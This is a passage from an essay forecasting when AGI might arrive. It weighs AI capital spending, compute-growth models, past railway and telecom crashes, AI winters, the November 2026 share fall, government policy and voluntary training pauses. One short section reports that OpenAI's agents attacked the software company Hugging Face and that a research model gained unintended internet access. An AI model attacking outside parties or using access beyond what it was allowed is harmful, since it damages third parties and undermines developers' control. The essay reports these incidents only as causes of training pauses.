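| 2026 | $0.8 trillion (2.4% of GDP) | $0.8 trillion (2.4%) |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion (4.6%) | $1.1 trillion (3.4%) |
| 2028 | $3.0 trillion (9%) | $1.6 trillion (5%) |
| 2029 | $5.9 trillion (17%) | $2.3 trillion (7%) |
| 2030 | $11.6 trillion (33%) | $3.3 trillion (9%) |
| 2031 | $23 trillion (63%) | $4.7 trillion (13%) |
| 2032 | $45 trillion (121%) | $6.8 trillion (18%) |

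At the faster rate, five companies would spend almost as much in 2029 as all American businesses and households normally invest in total, including in homes and factories. That is implausible without a radical change in the economy. At the slower rate, they would reach that level in 2032. The companies can raise money and build abroad, but this wouldn't sustain the growth for much longer. American GDP is roughly a quarter of the world's, so their spending would reach the same percentage of world GDP about two years later at the faster rate and about four years later at the slower one.

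Growth will probably slow well before then. Spending during the railway boom averaged less than 2.5 percent of GDP, and AI capex would pass 4 percent in 2027 or 2028. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", according to Wachter and Wachter. Spending reaches that level in both columns, though not until 2029 in the slower one.

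### Why the chance of AGI might fall after 2030

Training compute has grown mostly because spending has risen, so its growth will slow once spending stops growing faster than the economy. If AI progress depends on growth in compute, the yearly chance of AGI should then fall.

Davidson's model, which counts each 20 percent increase in compute as one trial, gives a rough estimate of the drop. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent trend, amounts to about eight trials a year, while growth of 40 percent a year, roughly what cheaper chips alone would allow, amounts to fewer than two. With his first-trial probability of 1/300 and updated trial counts, the yearly chance of AGI falls from about 1.4 percent to about 0.3 percent. These percentages leave out all the evidence from current AI systems, so their ratio is more useful than their level.

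A higher yearly chance before 2030 doesn't mean AGI will probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10 percent chance in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3 percent in each year after that. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 34 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in 2039. But if 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster should move the 50 percent date 14 years later, to 2053, because the years with the highest chance will have passed.

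The argument depends heavily on whether progress comes from percentage growth in compute or from the absolute amount. If each large experiment has some chance of producing the missing idea, a decade of flat spending at $2 trillion a year would allow far more experiments than all of AI's history up to 2026. The yearly chance of AGI might then stay high or even rise after spending levelled off. Davidson assumes that progress depends on percentage growth, which is reasonable for most research, but nobody knows how well this assumption fits the search for AGI.

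The largest training runs could also keep growing for a while after total spending slowed. Developers use much of their compute to serve customers and run smaller experiments, and they could shift more of it to training a single system. But they would lose revenue, which would be hard to justify to shareholders just as money was getting scarcer.

New data centres also take time to build and use. Money that a company commits in 2029 may not produce a trained model until 2031, so the most likely years for AGI to arrive could come somewhat after the years when spending grows fastest. In Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, companies are still working on 118 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2032.

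AI might also raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. The table assumes that GDP grows by 3 percent a year regardless of AI, but in the Wachters' scenarios AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. If AI systems did that much valuable work, companies could afford to spend far more on them. But AI would already have to be transforming the economy, so this argument mostly supports people who expect AGI or something close to it before spending reaches the limit.

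The limit on spending could matter less if AI speeds up its own development, because better algorithms would replace some of the extra chips. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a limit on spending could slow that progress too.

Investors could also stop paying for growth sooner than the table suggests. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI industry will need about $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on its investment, so revenue must grow roughly 80 percent a year from today's $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that, by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but such a pace is far harder to sustain for a large industry than for one young company. If revenue fell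 short in 2027 or 2028, spending might level off at about 3 or 4 percent of GDP. The yearly chance of AGI would then begin to fall before 2030, and forecasters who had counted on several more years of rapid growth should lower their estimates of the chance of AGI this decade.

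## What happened when earlier investment booms and AI funding surges ended?

If AI revenue falls short, companies may cut their spending, as railway and telecoms companies did when their booms ended, rather than hold it steady. AI research has also lost much of its funding twice, though the sums were tiny by comparison. In most of these cases investors lost a great deal, but the technology was harmed much less.

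### Railways and telecoms

Between 1844 and 1847, Parliament authorised about 9,000 miles of new railway in Britain, about four times the length then open. Buyers of new shares paid only a deposit, often 10 percent, and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Share prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two-thirds by 1850. Construction kept growing until 1847 because companies were still collecting the money that shareholders had promised. That year, it took about 7 percent of national income. Yearly investment then fell by roughly three-quarters in about five years.

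Shareholders bore most of the losses, and many had to keep paying for shares whose price had already collapsed. Companies left about a third of the authorised lines unbuilt. But the railway network nearly tripled between 1844 and 1850, to more than 6,000 miles, and passenger numbers roughly doubled over the next ten years.

American railways depended more on borrowing. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Builders laid about 7,000 miles of track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. Many railways defaulted on their bonds, a lot of which belonged to European investors. Trains kept running on the existing lines, and by the early 1880s companies were laying more track each year than before the crash. The Northern Pacific had stopped at Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota. It didn't resume serious construction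 until 1879 and finished the line in 1883.

The Northern Pacific Railroad is a worrying comparison for AGI because a crash can stop an unfinished project for years, even though it does little harm to a technology that people already use.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable believing that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fibre carry many more signals, so the companies ended up with far more capacity than they could sell. American carriers cut their investment by about half between 2000 and 2003, and a decade after the peak they were still spending much less. Shareholders and lenders lost heavily. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time, and a Singaporean company bought control of Global Crossing's worldwide network for $250 million.

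Internet traffic kept doubling every year through the crash, because most of the new fibre was idle and could absorb the growth. AI has no such spare capacity yet. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) cites the credit-rating agency Moody's as saying that buyers have reserved almost all the memory chips that manufacturers will make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028.

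### The AI winters

Governments, not investors, ended AI's first boom. By 1966 American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation. That year the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost. The programs looked up words and applied grammar rules, but often couldn't determine which meaning a word had in a given sentence. ALPAC recommended more research on language and better tools for human translators, but the agencies mostly stopped funding machine translation. A few groups continued, and by the late 1970s a Canadian program was translating weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

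The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's Science Research Council. In his 1973 report, he blamed the field's disappointing results on "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step must consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead and 10 billion to plan ten, so methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones. AI funding then ended at all but a few British universities.

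In 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use, and DARPA became less willing to give AI laboratories open-ended grants. In 1976 DARPA ended a five-year programme on speech recognition, even though Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had met the goal of recognising about 1,000 words. Harpy was slow and understood only sentences that fitted a rigid grammar. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere kept working on speech recognition using statistical methods, which later became standard.

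In the 1980s, companies led the next boom with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to check and complete customers' orders, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. But staff had to write and update thousands of rules by hand, and the systems tended to fail on cases that nobody had anticipated. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language for AI. Around 1987, much cheaper ordinary workstations began to run the same programs, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

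Mass-produced chips also overtook Japan's Fifth Generation project. Starting in 1982, the Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on computers that would use many processors at once for logical reasoning. The project had working machines by 1992, but few companies wanted them, and the reasoning programs still needed people to enter knowledge by hand.

These cuts probably delayed AI less than people often assume, because much of the money had gone to methods that turned out to be dead ends. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the standard way of training neural networks in 1986, when most of the money was going to expert systems, and others developed it through the AI winter that followed. In about 1990, IBM's researchers began using statistical methods to translate text, drawing on the bilingual records of Canada's parliament. In 1970 they would have lacked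 both the computers and the digital text to do this, even with generous funding.

Nobody can know what AI researchers would have found with more money, though. Moravec noted that the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, because laboratories used falling prices to buy more computers rather than faster ones. With more funding, someone might have trained larger neural networks years earlier. The AI winters are also an uncertain guide to the effects of a funding cut today, because most researchers then needed only modest computers, while progress now depends heavily on growth in compute.

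### What is different about this boom

Much of what AI companies are buying will not stay useful for decades, as rails and buried fibre do. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. After a long slump, the buildings and grid connections would still be valuable, but most of the chips would be out of date. Owners would probably keep old chips running for longer than usual because they would be buying fewer new ones.

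The AI industry also has large revenues. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that none of 180 technology executives surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, but they answered between May and July, before share prices fell. Companies with large revenues can also fail, as WorldCom did when it couldn't pay its debts despite having tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

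Debt is becoming more important because companies' spending has outgrown the cash they generate. The Irish Times (2026) reports that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 38 percent of operating cash flow in 2020 to 69 percent in 2025, and will reach 113 percent in 2026. Alphabet and Microsoft still expect to spend slightly less than they generate that year, but Amazon will spend 36 percent more and Oracle 138 percent more.

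Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt in these companies' accounts. A technology company can have investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one data centre, borrows to build it and rents it out. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and disclose little about their loans. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, a venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent. Meta rents the site on leases that initially last only four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it leaves and the site has lost too much value.

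The seven largest AI firms will owe more than $800 billion by the end of 2026, and their leases, guarantees and other commitments could cost them more than $3 trillion, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). The $3 trillion is a maximum spread over many years, and some of it pays for electricity and computing that the firms will use, so it isn't directly comparable with ordinary debt. But because of these commitments, the firms couldn't quickly cut all their costs if revenue disappointed.

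Large companies also finance their own customers. Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, which use the money to buy or rent chips from their investors. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia might lose a customer and have to cover that rent at the same time.

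Barr thinks debt is limited enough that he worries less about direct losses than about hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. If prices dropped, these funds might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

AI shares had been sliding since early October. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections then raised fears of limits on data centres, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks its largest companies, lost $2.5 trillion, and an index of chipmakers fell 12 percent, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Analysts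 at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

By the end of the month, the Nasdaq-100 was about 17 percent below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Chipmakers' shares had fallen 40 to 45 percent, and Oracle's were 70 percent below their 2025 peak. The index's fall was serious, but much smaller than the Nasdaq's 78 percent drop between 2000 and 2002.

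Weaker borrowers now find it very expensive to raise money. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18 percent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). But Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most ever. Its shares at one point fell below the offering price but rose to 45 percent above it by early December.

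Companies have not yet cut their spending, and Moody's expects it to keep growing in 2027. But in a November survey by Bank of America, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Share prices aren't a reliable sign of when spending will fall, since British railway construction grew for two years after railway shares peaked. The companies should start giving their plans for 2027 in late January.

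Press warnings are a poor guide to whether a crash is coming. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (McGeever, 2026) describes a study of almost 800,000 articles from *The Economist* over 170 years. The articles implied an average 20 percent chance of a major market collapse within six months, but a collapse followed only about 5.7 percent of the time. The same study puts the probability that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September as high as 97 percent.

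### If compute growth halves for three years

Compute growth can slow without a crash. In July, UBS expected growth in the large cloud companies' capex to slow to 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, the companies' annual compute purchases would grow 1.75-fold in 2027, compared with about 2.8-fold in 2026. At the 2027 rate, purchases would take roughly two years to grow as much as in 2026.

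Suppose a slump from 2027 to 2029 halves the pace of growth in training compute, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year. The resulting delay in reaching a given level of effective compute is

delay = tenfold increases lost during the slump × years per tenfold increase afterwards

The table shows the delay in two cases. In the first, growth returns in 2030 to its earlier pace of a tenfold increase every eleven months. In the second, investors don't come back and each tenfold increase takes two and a half years. The delays apply to any level of effective compute that developers would have reached after 2029 if growth had stayed fast until then.

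| Three-year slump | Shortfall in effective compute | Delay if fast growth returns | Delay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep improving threefold a year | 10-fold | 10 months | 2.4 years |
| Compute and algorithms both improve at half the pace | 50-fold | 18 months | 4.2 years |
| Training budgets fall by half and stay there, algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 300-fold | 26 months | 6.2 years |

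The bottom row is closest to the telecoms crash. Even then, if fast growth returns, the delay is shorter than the slump because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth. On that assumption, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to eight during the slump. AI systems would then complete tasks that take people a working month in about September 2027 instead of spring 2027, and tasks that take a working year around the start of 2030 instead of mid-2028. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the slump falls before them.

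The effect on a probability forecast can be larger. The forecaster who gave AGI a 10 percent chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, and 3 percent a year after that, had a 34 percent probability of AGI by the end of 2030. If the slump halves the yearly chance for three years, that probability falls to 23 percent. The year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived moves from 2039 to 2041 if the slump only postpones the 10 percent years, and to 2045 if those years are lost.

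### Would the delay be short or long?

There are good reasons to expect that a crash would delay AGI only briefly. If the five largest spenders halved their capital spending, they would still spend about as much as in 2025. That would add to the world's computing power, because the chips due for retirement cost far less than that in total. If weak demand caused the crash, developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. Companies with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners.

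A funding collapse could delay AGI for a long time because some AI developers can't pay for their own research. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, fifteen times its annualised revenue, and it still makes heavy losses. If investors stopped funding it, its suppliers would suffer too. Chipmakers might cancel new factories, which take years to build, so chips could remain scarce after demand recovered. Investors who had lost a lot of money might also stay away. After earlier booms ended, American railway construction passed its old peak within about a decade, but telecoms investment took far longer to recover.

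A slump of this size seems most likely to cause a delay of one to two years, with a smaller chance of four years or more. The longer delay becomes more likely if AI companies default on a large scale, because lenders as well as shareholders would then be reluctant to fund the next round of data centres.

If spending fell because AI systems had stopped improving or customers found them useless, that cause would be a further reason to expect AGI later. The November fall is weak evidence of either problem. The Indian brokerage JM Financial, quoted by NDTV Profit, attributes it to higher interest rates, political opposition to data centres and doubts about the financing, and notes that earnings stayed strong. OpenAI's flat revenue is more relevant to AI's usefulness, but the figures cover only two months at one company, and the people who disclosed them largely blamed the poor reception of a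 single model.

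## How do governments' present stances on AI affect the date?

Governments can delay AGI by limiting chips, construction or training, and they can speed its arrival by funding research or finding land and electricity for developers. So far they have done little of either. No law in the United States, the European Union or China caps the size of a training run, and no public AI programme spends nearly as much as private companies do. Still, investors sold AI shares in November 2026 partly because they feared that a Democratic Congress would restrict data centres.

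### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. People who think a state could speed up AI usually cite that project and the Apollo moon landings. The table draws on *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service comparison that also covers a less successful case.

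| Programme | Decision | Result | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Tentative approval January 1942, final approval December 1942 | First bomb test, July 1945 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Funding approved 1961 | Moon landing, July 1969 | 0.4% |
| Energy research after the 1973 oil crisis | Several, from 1974 | No single result | 0.1% |

Both successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, started from fairly settled science. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and by 1941 British physicists had estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction the same month President Roosevelt gave the project his final approval. The remaining work was still very difficult. The Army built plants for two different fuels because nobody knew which would work, and a project expected to cost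 $148 million cost $2.2 billion. But most of that money paid for factories, not for finding out whether a bomb was possible. Apollo needed much bigger rockets and a great deal of engineering, but no new physics.

Nobody has done a calculation for AGI like the one the British physicists did for uranium. Cotra's estimates of the compute required spanned 17 orders of magnitude. The Manhattan Project is a reasonable comparison if larger versions of today's models will be enough, because the remaining work would be mostly construction. If an important idea is missing, better comparisons are Japan's Fifth Generation project and the "war on cancer" that the United States declared in 1971, where governments had money and a goal but no reliable method.

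The Congressional Research Service attributes energy research's weaker record, compared with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, to conflicting goals and the need to sell its results in a market. The government was the only customer for atomic bombs and moon rockets. AGI research has a similar problem with its goals, because people don't agree on what AGI is.

### What a state could add

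Private companies already spend more on AI than the United States spent on either project at its peak. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* counts the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights and robotic missions. At the same share of GDP, that effort would have cost $702 billion in 2019, about 3.3 percent of that year's GDP. By a generous count, the five largest AI spenders' capital expenditure for 2026 alone equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP.

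A programme that took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 2026 would cost about $126 billion, a sixth of what those five companies will spend. If it gave AI developers a sixth more compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range, they would reach that level five weeks earlier than without the programme. The gain would be smaller if the government's purchases drove up the price of chips.

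A government could gain more time by combining what companies already have. If it merged three developers with equal amounts of compute, the joint project would have three times the compute each had alone, equivalent to about eight months of growth. This would work only once, and secrecy and the lack of competition might reduce the gain.

Existing public programmes are far smaller. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, about 0.1 percent of the EU's annual GDP. A month later, China announced a state-backed venture fund that aims to raise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years for AI and several other technologies. Chinese provinces, state banks and state-owned companies also fund AI, so the venture fund is only part of the total. The American Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, gives scientists AI tools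 and access to government supercomputers, but it aims to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

Faster permits and more electricity may be a better way for governments to speed up AI development, since money can't quickly buy either. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, so it could help some projects and make others more expensive.

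### Washington after the elections

Federal policy on AI safety still consists mostly of promises. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected the industry's own calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They still can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Even if every Democrat agreed, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans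 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The bills in Congress would affect the date very differently. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause AI systems trained on more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-4 took about twice that much compute, so the pause would cover every leading developer. This bill is also the least likely of them to pass.

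The FRONTIER Act, which has had bipartisan support, would delay developers much less. Lau and colleagues report that a planned revision would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. An audit delays AGI only if developers have to wait for it. Whether they do could depend on the federal testing centre, CAISSI, if Congress gave it the job of auditing. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent staff and leadership changes have affected the centre's capacity.

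National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* says chip export controls and online safety measures for children have the best chance of becoming law, and warns that many other proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. A serious accident could change that by winning over the Republicans whose votes Democrats need.

### State laws and data centres

Congress is now less likely to override state laws on AI, so those laws will probably remain the strictest binding rules in the US. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither limits how much compute a developer may use, so their direct effect on when AGI arrives is probably negligible.

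Local opposition to data centres could matter more. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, or about 33 out of 45, according to a count cited by Landes. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, but the measures still limit compute.

Suppose, pessimistically, that the construction pauses UBS warned about leave developers with 30 percent less total compute than they would otherwise have. They would make up the difference in less than three months if their compute was still growing fivefold a year, or in just over a year if growth had already slowed to 40 percent a year. Developers could avoid part of the loss by building in more permissive states or abroad.

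### Chips, Europe and China

American export controls slow China down, and they might slightly speed up American developers by leaving them more chips. The policy has been erratic. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but that none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties now want tighter limits in the annual defence bill.

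The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. A company could respond by releasing the model elsewhere first, which would delay its use in Europe without delaying its development.

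China's rules also apply mainly to release. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment that deals largely with the chatbots' output. They can still train larger models for research. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which could eventually lead to joint limits, but the agreement itself imposes none. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto).

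### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The only halts to frontier training in 2026 were ones that companies chose themselves. In the summer, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It stopped training again in late September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

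In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for a longer and more deliberate slowdown, though he did not propose stopping training. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He wanted to place outside evaluators inside every leading company, then have companies in democracies coordinate, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

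In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers this kind of rule, along with safety requirements at set levels of capability, to a cap on compute.

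The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once AI begins to build its own successors. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The legal version could therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because developers could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

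A voluntary pause at one company may not delay AGI at all. If a rival is equally close, the date depends on when the rival gets there. The paused company can also catch up, because it still receives new chips. If its compute grows fivefold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can be about 20 percent larger.

### A one-year slowdown

Suppose that governments agree on a rule that halves the growth exponent of training compute for one year. Compute then grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, instead of 5. At the end of the year developers have 2.2 times less than they would have had, and when normal growth resumes they need six months to make up the difference. More generally,

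delay = length of slowdown × (1 − slowed growth exponent / normal growth exponent)

The answer changes if AGI depends on effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows the delay if algorithms keep improving threefold a year during the slowdown, and the delay if their growth exponent also halves. The last column assumes that rapid growth never resumes, and that compute then grows by 40 percent a year and algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year.

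| What slows for one year | Delay if fast growth resumes | Delay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| Compute and algorithms | 6 months | 18 months |

A slowdown in the late 2020s could set developers back more than the same slowdown earlier, because it would use up one of the last years in which they could afford to expand so quickly.

### Unused chips

These figures assume that developers can't stockpile compute during the slowdown. If a rule limited training but not chip purchases, developers could later use the chips they had saved to make up much of the lost time. The economist Li Gan models this for the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Without a slowdown, the period in the model lasts 18 months and compute doubles every six months.

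*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how long a complete pause in capability research would delay the end of this 18-month period. By this formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only about five months. The same pause starting in month 12 delays it by about nine, because developers then have more compute standing idle and lose more research. The 18 months come from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than measurements, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact delays. Gan notes that a burst of rapid progress after a pause could itself be dangerous.

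### Rivals

If American developers stop and Chinese ones don't, a Chinese developer could eventually overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. On these assumptions, the United States could stop for about a year before losing its lead. Tighter chip controls could extend that time.

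An agreement with China would allow a longer pause, but the agreement would become harder to keep over time because both countries would go on adding compute, so either could break it and advance faster than before. After two years, the follower in Gan's example could catch up in less than six months instead of 12. The agreement in this example is sustainable for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Critics of Amodei want a much longer pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China.

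### If AI does the research

The table's other large uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving while compute was restricted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, expects developers to partly offset a shortage of compute by putting more effort into algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithms slow down along with compute, as in the bottom row of the table. The difference between these two assumptions becomes very large if the restriction is permanent. Using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, the second paper found that slower growth in compute would delay by seven years the arrival of AI systems that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time.

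A cap on compute would leave developers with fewer AI systems to do research, because those systems also run on chips. But if the systems could find much better algorithms using the chips developers already had, a waiting period like Amodei's would delay AGI longer than a cap would, because it would keep the newest models out of the research.

The measures in force in December 2026 have probably delayed AGI by a few weeks, and limits on data centres might add a few months to the delay later in the decade. Halving the pace of AI progress for one year would be a much stronger policy than any of these, but would change most forecasts only modestly. The forecaster who gave AGI a 10 percent chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, for example, would lower the total from 34 to 31 percent. An effective international ban on frontier development from the start of 2028 would reduce that total to the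 10 percent for 2027, but Trump has rejected even the milder slowdown that Amodei proposed.

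## How were earlier technologies governed, and what carries over to AGI?

Most of the AI laws in force in 2026 require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Early rules for other technologies were often just as light, and governments usually tightened them only after a fire, a death, a bankruptcy or a war. The tightening sometimes took decades. The length of the delay matters for AGI, and so does the reason each rule eventually worked, because a rule that suits a power station may not suit a program that anyone can copy.

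### Electricity

Edison's company began selling electricity from Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882. Fire insurers made the first serious safety rules, since they had to pay when bad wiring burned a building down. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, more than 100,000 bulbs lit the Palace of Electricity, and its jute covering often caught fire, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected the fair's wiring, founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products. UL Research Institutes' own account, *Our History*, says the fair had no major electrical fire, so small fires were enough to prompt action.

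In March 1896, insurers, engineers, and street-railway and telegraph companies met in New York to agree on one set of wiring rules. Their work led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. The code wasn't a law, but owners who ignored it could have trouble getting insurance, and cities later copied it into their building regulations.

Governments took longer to control prices. Electric companies needed a city's permission to run wires along its streets, and some cities threatened to take over the companies. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, urged other executives to accept state control of their rates in return for local monopolies. According to Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*, he expected monopolies to borrow more cheaply and preferred state officials to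 city politicians. Most of the executives disagreed at first.

In July 1907 Wisconsin gave its railroad commission power over electric companies and limited them to "reasonable" rates. New York also set up commissions that year, and *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities*, an early survey, describes how other states copied both. The companies' fear of the cities explains the new regulation better than the financial panic of 1907, which Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence* gives as one of the causes. The panic began in October, three months after Wisconsin acted.

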